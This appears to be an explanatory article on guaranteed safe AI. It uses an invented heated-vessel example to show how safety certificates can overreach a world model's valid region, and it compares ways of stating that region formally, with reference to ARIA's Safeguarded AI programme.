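# Machine-checkable statements of where a world model is valid, in guaranteed safe AI

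## World models, safety proofs and validity statements

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to give a mathematical guarantee about the harm an AI system can cause. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and argued that testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee, because testers can miss a failure and a system in use meets situations that the tests did not cover. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, runs a related programme called Safeguarded AI, due to end in 2027.

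The guarantee depends on three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the AI system's actions. A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often an upper bound on the probability of harm. A verifier is a program that establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or checks a proof that it does. Without a world model, a verifier could check only requirements on the system's inputs and outputs, but most harm comes from the outputs' later effects on the environment.

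If a world model leaves out a chemical reaction, a safety proof based on that model leaves it out too. Every model omits something, so engineers usually use each model only under conditions where the omissions do not matter. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can state those conditions formally, so that a verifier can check them too, and about how much that would achieve.

### A heated vessel

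In an invented example, a vessel holds a liquid at temperature x, in degrees Celsius. In each time step the temperature changes by u + w, where u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance, such as a draught, that can take any value between −1 and 1. The controller heats (u = +1) below 55 °C and cools (u = −2) at 55 °C or above. Harm means reaching 90 °C.

The engineers who built the model declare it valid from 20 to 60 °C. Above 60 °C, a reaction that the model omits adds 4 degrees a step. At 70 °C, the model therefore predicts that the vessel cools by 1 to 3 degrees a step, when it actually warms by 1 to 3 degrees.

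This controller is far simpler than any AI system, but a neural network could replace it without changing the structure of the argument. The approach works however the controller was made, as long as the verifier can establish the consequences of its actions.

### The formal definition

An appendix to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues puts the idea into symbols. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. Write Π for the set of all policies, M for the set of all world models, Δ(X) for the probability distributions over a set X, and P(X) for the subsets of X. Then:

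- A world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). For each state and action it returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes next and which state comes next.
- A safety specification is a function ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]. It gives every pair of a policy and a model a score between 0 and 1.
- A verifier is an algorithm V : Π × M → P([0, 1]) that computes or estimates this score. Because it returns a set of values, a verifier that can only narrow the score down to an interval still qualifies.

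A guaranteed safe AI system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ for which the score V(π, m) lies in some permissible set. The definition doesn't specify what the score means. For the vessel, a natural choice is to use the lowest probability of staying below 90 °C that the model allows, and to permit only a score of exactly 1.

The set of distributions is the least familiar part of the definition. The set can contain just one distribution, but often the evidence does not determine which one is right. The model then returns a credal set, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces to the philosopher Isaac Levi. The entry compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one precise probability function. Its standard illustration is an urn of ninety marbles, thirty red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. All the members give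 red a probability of 1/3. Their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3, which are the set's lower and upper envelopes for blue. The members also agree that blue and yellow together have a probability of 2/3, which separate intervals for the two colors would not show.

Nobody has stated how often each value of w occurs in the vessel. The credal set at temperature x therefore contains every distribution over the interval from x + u − 1 to x + u + 1, including the one in which w always equals 1. A cautious verifier computes its bound for the worst distribution in the set. *Safeguarded AI*, director Ammann's plan for the ARIA programme as of May 2026, calls for modelling languages that can express both Bayesian uncertainty, where each possibility can be given a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, where it cannot.

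Researchers in formal verification work with almost the same object. In a Markov decision process, each state and action fixes one distribution over next states. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) defines the robust version by replacing that distribution with a set of distributions, and then looks for the strategy that does best against the worst of them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the simplest variety, which has a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each transition. For example, a cooling step might bring the vessel below 55 °C with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. An efficient algorithm finds the worst case within such intervals, so working tools exist for this part of the definition.

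### What a certificate covers

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faulty third-party libraries among the sources of error in verification tools. The remedy is a certificate, which is evidence for a claim that a small trusted program can check, whoever or whatever produced it. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program to check one can be just a few hundred lines long. ARIA wants its programme to produce certificates in the form of efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification.

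One certificate designed by Chatterjee and colleagues bounds the probability of ever reaching a bad state. It gives each state a number between 0 and 1, the claimed upper bound on that probability. The checker recomputes each number. For a bad state, the result is 1. For any other state, it is the average of the claimed bounds for the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Where the model leaves a choice open, the checker uses the option that gives the highest result. If no recomputed number exceeds the claimed one, a classical theorem on fixed points implies that the claimed bounds hold at every state. The checker needs no search or simulation. The researchers proved the method sound in Isabelle/HOL, a program for computer-checked mathematics, and generated a verified checker from that proof.

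Their method covers models with finitely many states, so this example restricts the vessel's temperature and disturbance to whole numbers. The claimed value of v is 0 below 90 °C and 1 from 90 °C up. From 54 °C or lower, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees, so it cannot exceed 56 °C. From 55 to 89 °C, it falls by at least 1 degree. No state below 90 °C therefore leads to 90 °C or above. Every recomputed value matches the claimed one, and the checker accepts that, in the model, harm has probability zero from any start below 90 °C. The calculation is correct, but it includes temperatures from 61 to 89 °C, where the real vessel behaves quite differently from the model.

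Nothing in the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ would have prevented it. The function m has a value at every state and action, and its output at 70 °C has the same form as its output at 40 °C. The definition does not include a validity region, although the body of the paper calls for world models that represent their own domain of applicability. A careful modeller could have m return a very wide credal set wherever knowledge is lacking, but the definition does not require this, and an auditor who reads m cannot tell which of its narrow sets are based on evidence. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) raises a closely related objection to the definition, that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic when the whole class of models is wrong.

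It is not hard to add a statement of scope to a certificate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which deals with the reliability of AI agents working in stages, defines a certificate as a bound, the assumptions behind it and a scope. The scope lists the mix of tasks, the versions of the AI models and how the agents are connected, and the certificate does not apply outside it.

### The parts of a validity statement

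Engineers who build simulations have an older name for such a declaration, the validity frame. *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice*, by Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues, presents one for an electrical resistor. It compares the predictions of Ohm's law, under which current rises in proportion to voltage, with currents measured at an ambient temperature of 50 °C. The law held to within 0.001 amperes from 0 to 48.1 volts. Above that voltage other physical effects came into play, and the limit was different at other ambient temperatures.

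Few models come with such an explicit record of where they are valid. *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (2025) notes that the boundaries of a model's validity are sometimes poorly documented or not fully understood. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames* (Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues) reports finding no precise and general definition of validity frames in the literature.

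A validity statement used with a safety proof needs five parts: a region D, an error bound ε that holds inside D, a time span T, the set of policies it covers, and the evidence for it. The first four combine into the claim that, as long as the state is in D, a covered policy is in control, and T has not run out, the real next state follows a distribution within ε of some distribution in the credal set of the world model m.

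D consists of states and, usually, surrounding conditions. Van Mierlo and colleagues call these conditions influencing factors. They are properties of the environment, such as the resistor's ambient temperature, that the model does not control but that can alter its behaviour or range of validity.

A validity region means little without its error bound, because the region changes with the bound. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) uses the example of approximating sin x by x, which is valid up to about 14 degrees with a tolerance of 1 per cent and up to about 31 degrees with a tolerance of 5 per cent. In engineering for automated driving, *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) treats a simulation model as at most "sufficiently valid" for a given application. For the vessel, the disturbance w already serves as an error bound, since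 inside D the real temperature always lands within 1 degree of x + u.

The time span matters partly because small errors can accumulate. An error of half a degree per step, always in the same direction, adds up to 50 degrees after a hundred steps. A model can also work on one time scale and fail on another. *Making Models That Matter* (2026), a guide to modelling in systems biology, warns that a model validated for steady-state flows may not be valid for how quantities change over time. Equipment also ages, so a statement that was true at commissioning can become false even if the temperature stays the same.

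Policies belong in the validity statement because a model has usually been compared only with the behaviour that a particular controller produced. Records from a gentle controller contain little about what happens under an aggressive one. Biglari, Denil and Gomes give a similar example in *Validity Frames for Self-Adaptive Systems*, using a simulated car suspension. Their optimiser chose a soft spring for speeds up to 45 metres per second and one almost three times as stiff for higher speeds. The model covered the whole range of speeds, but each setting's validity range included only the speeds at which the optimiser had tried it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes more broadly that safety claims do not carry over unchanged to different participants, time margins or schemes for updating the model.

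*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of models of data centres' electricity demand, sets a demanding standard for evidence. To validate a model for a stated use, its builders must freeze it and test it on independent data they held back, and the results must meet a criterion they chose beforehand. Agreement with data from one event supports a claim about that event only. To claim a range of conditions, the modellers must also show that every set of parameters consistent with their calibration data gives acceptable predictions throughout the range. By this standard the vessel's declaration is incomplete, because it has a region, an error bound and a controller, but its engineers have yet to add how long it holds and which trials support it.

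### Well-formedness, membership and accuracy

"Checking" a validity statement can refer to three separate jobs, and programs are not equally good at them.

Well-formedness is the easiest property to check. A program can confirm on its own that all five parts are present, that D refers only to quantities the statement defines, and that the error bound is a non-negative number in the right unit. It would also accept a declared region of 20 to 600 °C, because this check doesn't test whether the model is valid there.

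Checking membership means determining whether a given state lies in D. For the vessel, this means evaluating 20 ≤ x ≤ 60, which a program can also do alone once it has the value of x. Biglari and colleagues describe a yes-or-no version and a graded version, which measures how far a new situation lies from the experiments that validated the model. In a running plant, x comes from a thermometer, so an inaccurate reading can give the wrong answer. If D also depends on the purity of the liquid and nobody measures purity, the program can't check that condition.

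No program can establish on its own that a model is accurate, meaning that it stays within ε of the world throughout D. A program can compare predictions with ten thousand logged steps and report the largest error, but somebody still has to run the trials and vouch for the instruments, and the log covers only the states that the vessel visited. Van Mierlo and colleagues also allow comparison with a second, more detailed model. A computer can make that comparison alone, but the accuracy of the second model must then be established. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on binding AI agents to formal commitments, restates a point from 1985 that proofs connect a system to a model of it but do not connect the model to the world. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

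For the vessel, a program can confirm that "20 to 60 °C" is a proper interval and that a reading of 43 °C falls inside it. But a chemist has to find out in the laboratory whether the omitted reaction starts at 60 °C or already at 52 °C, a temperature the controller passes through in normal operation.

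## What the guaranteed safe AI proposals say about where their models hold

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent their own domain of applicability because a model rests on its designers' assumptions, which may hold only part of the time. They write that the domain of each piece of the model "must be represented and taken into account", along with the uncertainty about that piece. They also want people to be able to audit the model, or monitor its relevant parts while the system runs.

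The proposals do not specify a format for stating where a model is valid. They do apply the requirement to parts of the model, which matters when the model is large. A model of a whole chemical plant might describe the pumps accurately at any temperature but the reaction vessel only up to 60 °C. A proof about the pumps alone would then hold over a wider temperature range than a proof about the whole plant.

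The same paper also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, to overapproximate it, which means allowing for more behaviour than can really occur. If anyone could meet this requirement in full, validity regions would be unnecessary. But overapproximation makes some true claims impossible to prove. Suppose the vessel's engineers allow for 0 to 4 degrees of extra warming per step at every temperature. Their model now includes what really happens at 70 °C, but it also lets a cooling step change the temperature by anywhere from −3 to +3 degrees. The verifier therefore can't rule out a climb to 90 °C, even though the real vessel, started at 40 °C, never gets above 57 °C.

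Dalrymple and colleagues' case against relying on tests also applies to world models. If a car has driven a million miles without trouble, it probably fails less than once per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. Conditions may change, because people could start to drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them. A world model fitted to the same million miles would have the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that such shifts will happen, since powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. Even if engineers draw a validity region correctly for the current world, the AI system could therefore leave that region by changing the world.

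### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Several levels involve causal models, which represent what influences what and so can predict the effects of an intervention. The right-hand column shows how each level applies to the vessel.

| Level | World model | Example for the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code. | A controller trained on temperature logs |
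| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next temperature |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models made by humans | A program that proposes heating equations and gives the engineers' own equation a reasonable weight |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The engineers' equation, after a chemist has gone through it |
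| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | An equation derived from the physics of heat and of the reaction |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. | A proof that the controller only ever outputs +1 or −2 |

Version 1.1 of ARIA's programme thesis, which Dalrymple wrote as programme director, aimed for levels 2 to 4.

The scale describes how people made and checked a model, which is only an indirect measure of how well they know its limits. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models written by hand to give the best understanding of their assumptions and the clearest account of where they apply. Engineers have written such models for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they know or can control. Writing an accurate model entirely by hand may be impossible for AI systems that deal directly with people, the world economy or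 a sensitive ecosystem, so the limits of those models may be less clearly documented.

In those cases a machine has to produce the model. A language model could write it as a readable program that experts can audit, but the program's predictions may be inaccurate. A machine could instead learn the model from data, but many machine-learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. In theory, inferring a probability distribution over many possible models addresses this, because disagreement among them shows up as uncertainty. The exact calculation usually takes too much computation, so researchers have to approximate it.

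One system can combine several levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling engineered parts such as sensors very rigorously and social behaviour less so. They would represent people by a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for each one. The model of each part would then need its own statement of where it holds.

### Putting the region into the specification

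The paper's most definite proposal concerns models based on physics. Physics is unfinished, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that its best theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for example, seems to make no difference to today's AI systems. An engineer could therefore trust a proof based on those theories, as long as the specification also forbids the AI system from creating conditions outside those domains.

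For the vessel, the specification would change from "x stays below 90" to "x stays below 90 and between 20 and 60". The verifier needs no changes, because the region is just one more condition on the state. A start at 70 °C, which counted as safe under the earlier certificate, would immediately violate the new specification.

The proposal depends on someone already knowing where the model is valid. Physicists know a good deal about where their theories break down, but few other modellers know this about their own models. Dalrymple and colleagues add that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for safety. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. Those facts have to come from observation, which is uncertain. Verifying models against basic physics would also take an immense amount of computing,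 so they suggest building models in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Each layer's approximation would have its own domain of validity.

A footnote in the paper instead counts the model's errors as part of the guarantee. Suppose the specification covers n time steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. A policy that is certain to be safe under the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over a thousand steps but only 37 per cent over ten thousand.

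The formula works if ε limits the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. However, a single value of ε contains an implicit claim about the validity region. The vessel's model is reliable at 40 °C and always wrong at 70 °C, so anyone who gives it a small ε is also claiming that the vessel rarely reaches 70 °C.

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world may be too complex for any sufficiently accurate model. The AI systems that worry them most could carry out complicated plans reliably. If such systems are possible, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't help find where a particular model stops being accurate enough.

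### What ARIA asked researchers to build

ARIA turned these ideas into requirements for a modelling language. Several of the required features could express part of a validity statement, although ARIA introduced them for other purposes.

In the programme thesis, a typical certificate establishes that if a precondition A is true of a subsystem at time t₀, then the probability of a postcondition B at time t₁ lies within a certain range. If the subsystem is a vessel, A could be "the temperature is between 20 and 60 °C". That condition applies only at the start, but the model has to be accurate at every step up to t₁. Engineers could address this by dividing the claim into one-step claims, each with its own precondition. But an auditor still couldn't tell whether A is there because the vessel always starts in that range or because nobody has any evidence about other temperatures.

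Partial models, which give no answer for some inputs, come closer to a declared region. In its April 2024 call for theory proposals, ARIA asked for world models that can combine probability, nondeterminism (several possible outcomes with no probabilities attached) and partiality. The vessel's model could have no output above 60 °C, and its validity region would be the temperatures at which it has one. Mathematicians can represent partiality with subprobability distributions, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the model gives no answer.

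This protects people only if the verifier treats a missing answer as possible harm. A missing answer is also ambiguous, because computer scientists use partiality to represent calculations that never finish too. The mathematics was unsettled when Dalrymple wrote the thesis. One of the open problems it lists is that the known ways of combining all three kinds of uncertainty are not commutative, so the order in which a modeller combines two independent steps can change the result.

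The call also asked for models with several regimes and specified transitions between them. The vessel's engineers could write one equation for temperatures up to 60 °C and another, with the extra 4 degrees a step, for higher temperatures, so that the combined model would be right at 70 °C too. Regimes work well once somebody has discovered the reaction. Before that, the engineers could at most add a regime in which anything may happen, and they would have to decide where it begins.

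ARIA also wanted the language to express relationships between models. One is sound abstraction, where a simple model allows every behaviour of a more detailed one. Another is approximation within a bounded distance, for which ARIA suggested the Hausdorff–Kantorovich distance in its call. The Kantorovich distance between two distributions depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. If one model predicts exactly 56 °C and another exactly 56.5 °C, they are half a degree apart. The Hausdorff distance extends this to sets of distributions by taking the largest distance from any distribution in either set to the nearest one in the other. A modeller could use this measure to give a validity statement's error bound ε an exact meaning for credal sets, although both it and sound abstraction compare models with each other rather than with the world.

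The thesis uses monitoring for part of the comparison between the model and the world. Dalrymple wanted software that checks, while the system runs, whether incoming data agree with the model of the environment, especially with the propositions that a safety proof relies on. The vessel's safety proof assumes that the disturbance w stays between −1 and 1, so a jump of 3 degrees beyond the expected temperature should raise an alarm. He also planned for a backup policy to take over when verification of the main one fails.

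A program that extracted those propositions from a certificate would automatically produce part of a validity statement. But it would list every proposition the proof used, which may include some that nobody has tested. The vessel's certificate uses the model's predictions from 61 to 89 °C, so the list would include them alongside the well-tested predictions at 40 °C.

ARIA's February 2025 call for software proposals required the programme's software to check the types of models and specifications, a check that resembles the well-formedness test described earlier. The software also had to check proofs in several formats, including Alethe, which automated solvers use, and Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Neither these requirements nor the April 2024 list of desired features includes a format for validity statements.

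ARIA also dealt with the limits of models by being selective about where to use them. According to the thesis, a suitable early application had a solid scientific consensus behind it, could be measured in enough detail, and was predictable in principle, without being too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions. These criteria would keep the programme away from subjects where models are poor, but a certificate would not record them in a form an auditor could check.

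### The change of direction

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award for developing specialised machine-learning systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected, and that he thought ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities the award was meant to develop. ARIA instead decided to broaden its mathematical toolkit beyond the original target, the control of physical systems, to include software, hardware and teams of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

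ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus, while letting existing projects finish. Ammann took over as director. The new focus makes the validity problem easier for the programme, at least for now. People design programs and the processors that run them, so they have written descriptions of how each should behave, whereas nobody designed the reaction in the vessel. But the programme also loses a planned chance to learn how well validity conditions work in physical plants. One track of the new funding is for adversarial evaluation, and attackers have good reason to look for assumptions that do not hold.

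Ammann's thesis of May 2026 keeps physical systems, in fields such as energy, transport and medical devices, as a later goal. It also keeps run-time monitoring as an additional layer of defence. AI now produces very large computer-checked proofs, so finding a proof is less often the obstacle. Ammann expects trust to come to depend on specifications and assumptions, and therefore asks for better auditing tools that would bring edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions to people's attention. For the vessel, a useful tool might report that the proof covers temperatures up to 89 °C but the laboratory records end at 60 °C. It could do this only if someone had stored the range of the records with the model.

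Ammann considers a weaker aim for scientific models, such as those of climates, epidemics and economies. Because the evidence comes from many kinds of sources and the causes are often uncertain, it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness. A program can check whether the parts of a model contradict one another or the available data. However, several consistent models can disagree about conditions that nobody has observed. The vessel's model and a model that includes the reaction are both consistent with every measurement up to 60 °C, but they give opposite predictions at 70 °C.

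### Assumptions and guarantees in one certificate

One piece of ARIA-funded research does provide a formal structure that could hold much of a validity statement. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, develop a theory of certificates that pair an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about what others can observe of it. In the simplest case, a component has a state s and receives an input i. Its next state is u(s, i), and an observer sees v(s). The certificate consists of three conditions: φ on states, α on inputs and γ on observations. A verifier has to prove two implications:

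- φ(s) ∧ α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i)). If the state satisfies φ and the input satisfies α, the next state satisfies φ too.
- φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s)). If the state satisfies φ, the observation satisfies γ.

For the vessel, let φ be "the temperature is below 90 °C", α be "w is between −1 and 1" and γ be "the thermometer shows less than 90 °C". If the thermometer is accurate, both implications hold in the model, and the certificate contains the same mistake as in the previous section. The assumption α is about what reaches the vessel from outside, but the error is in u, the description of the vessel itself.

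Engineers could correct this by treating the model's error as an input. In the more general version of the theory, the assumption α can depend on the current observation as well as the input, so they could choose "the thermometer shows 20 to 60 °C, and the next temperature is within 1 degree of x + u", where u is the controller's action. The certificate would then contain both a region and an error bound, but it would still have no place to record the evidence for the assumption or the date it expires.

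Capucci and Myers focus mainly on how to combine certificates. Suppose a ventilation system causes the draughts around the vessel, and its certificate guarantees that they change the temperature by at most 1 degree a step. This implies the vessel's assumption about w, so the two certificates combine into one for the whole installation. If the ventilation certificate allowed changes of up to 2 degrees, the two would not combine, and the engineers would find the mismatch before switching anything on. This approach fits the original requirement that each piece of a model should have its own domain of applicability. Another rule lets engineers certify a simplified model and transfer the result to a more detailed one that it simulates.

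Capucci and Myers have so far developed only the theory, and they leave practical implementations to future work. They did not design their certificates as validity statements.

Their projects are two of the 22 theory projects that ARIA has funded. As of August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the 22 as active and seven as closed. It is unclear from the titles alone whether another team has designed a format for validity statements. Likely places to find one are Ohad Kammar's closed project at Edinburgh, on the core representation for the whole programme; Alessandro Abate's active project at Oxford, on certifying AI agents in the world; and CatColab, a collaborative modelling environment from the Topos Institute, which Ammann's thesis lists as further reading.

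The theory teams are also supposed to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the programme's languages. Under ARIA's April 2025 schedule, they were to give it to the software teams in September 2026. That month, ARIA's list of funded projects still described the definition as an intended output.

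## What a safety proof says about a state outside the declared region

The certificate for the vessel gave a harm probability of zero for every starting temperature below 90 °C, including some at which the model is wrong. Declaring a region D of 20 to 60 °C changes this only if the proof uses D, which it can do in at least five ways. For a vessel at 65 °C, the results range from "safe" to "certain harm in the worst case".

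### Three ways to be outside

In the simplest case, the system starts outside D. For example, someone fills the vessel with liquid at 65 °C and switches the controller on. The verifier has both the starting temperature and the region, so it can compare them.

The model may also predict a path that starts inside D and leaves it. With the controller as built, this can't happen, because a vessel that starts in D stays between 20 and 60 °C in the model. But if the engineers raised the switching temperature from 55 to 59 °C, the model would allow a vessel at 58.9 °C to reach 60.9 °C in one step, and a verifier that works through the model's predictions would find that path.

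The real vessel can also be outside D while the model places it inside. If the thermometer reads 5 degrees low, the controller and the model both use 58 °C when the liquid is at 63 °C. Or someone might open a steam valve, making the temperature jump from 59 to 64 °C when the model allows at most 58 °C. Neither event is part of the model, so no calculation with the model can reveal it. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) argue that every model of physics deviates from reality, and that only measurements during operation can show whether its assumptions hold. How a proof handles D therefore matters only for exits from D that the verifier can find in the model.

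### The region as an assumption

The most direct way to use the declared region D is to make it a condition of the safety claim: "If the temperature is between 20 and 60 °C, the vessel never reaches 90 °C." In logic, an "if A then B" statement is true whenever A is false. At 65 °C the condition is false, so the statement is true, but the engineers learn nothing about the vessel from it. "If the temperature is between 20 and 60 °C, the vessel explodes at once" is also true at 65 °C, for the same reason.

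*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of a bouncing ball. The claim that a ball starting at height H never rises above H is vacuously true of a ball that starts at any other height.

Such a proof is valid, but it covers only runs that start inside D. A reader who knows that the vessel is at 65 °C can work out that the proof does not apply. The danger is that people who rely on the result may not be told that it depends on the starting state. An operator whose summary sheet reads "verified: never reaches 90 °C" cannot tell from the sheet that the guarantee has this condition.

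### A default value

A modeller can instead have the model return a result for every state. Mathematicians who use proof assistants, programs for writing and checking formal proofs, do this routinely. For example, Isabelle/HOL and Lean both define x/0 as 0. *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (Paulson, 2021) explains that this causes no contradiction, because at worst the division sign stands for an operation slightly different from the usual one. The definition also lets mathematicians use the law (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z without checking that z is not 0, although x/x = 1 still needs x ≠ 0.

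Lean's mathematical library treats integrals in the same way: a function that cannot be integrated gets the integral 0. In an online discussion among Lean users, Doll, Gouezel and colleagues (2023) mention a change-of-variables formula that needs no check that the integral exists, because both sides are 0 when it doesn't. In Hanson, Brasca and Voss (2026), Hanson objects to the convention because mathematicians use the idea of an undefined quantity all the time. Wayne, in *divide by zero*, defends it as mathematically valid but adds that what suits a theorem prover may not suit a programming language.

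An arbitrary value outside the declared region is a more serious problem in a world model than in division by zero. Setting 1/0 to 0 cannot be wrong, because nothing in the world determines what 1/0 is, but a prediction about a vessel at 65 °C can be. A model that fits the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues still has to return a prediction at that temperature, and the engineers' equation gives a next temperature between 62 and 64 °C. The real vessel warms by 1 to 3 degrees a step and reaches 90 °C in 9 to 25 steps. A verifier that relies on the equation will therefore prove this vessel safe. A reader can recognise 1/0 = 0 as a convention, but "62 to 64 °C" looks like any other prediction.

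Paulson also describes a more cautious variant for cases with no natural default, in which the logic supplies a value about which nothing specific is known. For example, "the natural number less than 0" denotes some natural number α. One can prove that α = α and that α < α + 1, but not that α is 7. If the vessel's model returned an unknown temperature of this kind at 65 °C, nobody could prove that the vessel cools.

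However, the unknown value is still a single value. Paulson points out that the smallest even prime greater than 2 is the same α. By the same logic, a verifier could prove that two vessels at 65 °C under the same action always move to the same next temperature, even though draughts alone could make those temperatures differ.

### A proof that every query is defined

In some proof assistants, users must show that a division is defined before they can use its result. Agda's division takes a proof that the denominator is not zero as an extra argument. Mulligan (2015) writes in *Adventures in Formalization 4* that Agda tries to find this proof automatically, and the user has to supply one only when it can't. PVS, an older system, lets users define types such as "nonzero real number". Every specification then generates extra conditions, which Paulson says users must prove as part of the verification.

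For the vessel, the engineers would define the model only on D, from 20 to 60 °C. Whenever a proof used the model's prediction at some temperature, the verifier would also require a proof that the temperature lies in D. At 65 °C this would mean proving 20 ≤ 65 ≤ 60, which is false, so the verifier would reject the proof before anyone switched the vessel on. The earlier certificate used predictions for whole-number temperatures up to 89 °C, so it would fail at 61 °C. A proof for a start at 40 °C would still pass, because every temperature the model predicts from there lies in D. In effect, the engineers would have to prove that the modelled vessel stays in D.

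This style is laborious because each division needs its own proof that the divisor is not zero. A participant in a Lean discussion that included Marion and Loreaux (2025) suggested trying it on the expression 1/((2/3) + (4/5)), which requires three such proofs.

Another option is a free logic, in which users can reason directly about whether a term is defined. In such a logic, even x = x holds only if x is defined. Paulson reports that free logics have not caught on, and suggests this may be partly because they make users deal with definedness all the time, when it is seldom an issue in mathematics. This objection is weaker for world models, because whether the vessel's model applies at a given temperature is often the main thing an engineer needs to know.

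A requirement of definedness also allows no chance of leaving D. If the model gives a system a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving D, the proof fails, even if everyone involved would accept that risk.

### Any next state, or failure

An engineer who knows nothing about how the vessel behaves above 60 °C can write a model that allows any next temperature once the current one is outside D. Differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine programs with physics, can express this with the statement x := *, which gives x an arbitrary real value. The verifier must then consider every value.

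This treatment is sound, meaning that whatever the verifier proves also holds for the real vessel. The real vessel moves from 65 °C to between 66 and 68 °C, which is among the possible next states. Those states also include 90 °C and 500 °C, so the worst-case probability of harm from 65 °C is 1.

The harm bound can still be 0 inside the declared region when it is 1 outside. In the earlier certificate, the engineers would now enter 0 from 20 to 60 °C and 1 everywhere else. The checker accepts these numbers because no step in the model leads out of that range. Engineers who know something about how the system behaves outside the region can use a credal set to express that partial knowledge, instead of allowing any behavior. If they know only that the temperature changes by at most 5 degrees a step, the verifier can rule out harm for the first four steps when the system starts at 65 °C.

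A specification can also count leaving D as a failure, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose for models based on physics. A vessel at 65 °C has then already failed, whatever happens next. The verifier bounds the probability of "harm or exit", which is at least as large as the probability of harm alone, so the bound is sound as long as the model is accurate inside D. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving D, and no other way to fail, still gets a bound of one in a thousand, and people can decide whether to accept that risk.

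The two treatments give almost the same numbers. If the vessel leaves D at step n, the worst case under "anything may happen" is that it reaches 90 °C at step n + 1. If the vessel cannot go from D to 90 °C in one step, the worst-case probability of harm within n + 1 steps equals the worst-case probability of leaving D within n steps.

A harm probability of 1 could mean that the model predicts a disaster or that it predicts nothing, whereas a violation of "20 ≤ x ≤ 60" shows that the state left the declared region. However, counting every exit as a failure does not distinguish dangerous exits from harmless ones. A vessel left to cool to 19 °C overnight counts as a failure, just like one heating towards 90 °C.

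### The treatments compared

| Use of D | Result at 65 °C | Is it sound? | Is it informative? | Who is warned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an assumption | "If in D, then safe" is true | Yes | No | Only a reader who compares 65 °C with the condition |
| Default value outside D | The vessel cools to between 62 and 64 °C and is safe | No | It appears to be, but the prediction is false | Nobody |
| Every query must be defined | The verifier rejects the proof | Yes, because it makes no claim | Only about the state being outside D | The engineers, before operation |
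| Any next state allowed | The worst-case probability of harm is 1 | Yes | No | Anyone who reads the bound, but without the reason |
| Exit counts as failure | The vessel already violates the specification | Yes | Only about the state being outside D | Engineers and auditors, with the reason |

For a safety proof, the default value is the worst choice, and it is also what an engineer gets by writing down only an equation. The last three choices prevent a false assurance at 65 °C. But if the thermometer reads 60 °C while the liquid is at 65 °C, all five give the result "safe", because they evaluate a vessel at 60 °C.

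### Evolution domains

Differential dynamic logic illustrates how the region works as an assumption in practice, because its notation includes a place to state assumptions. The theorem prover KeYmaera X implements the logic, and engineers have used it to verify ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X.

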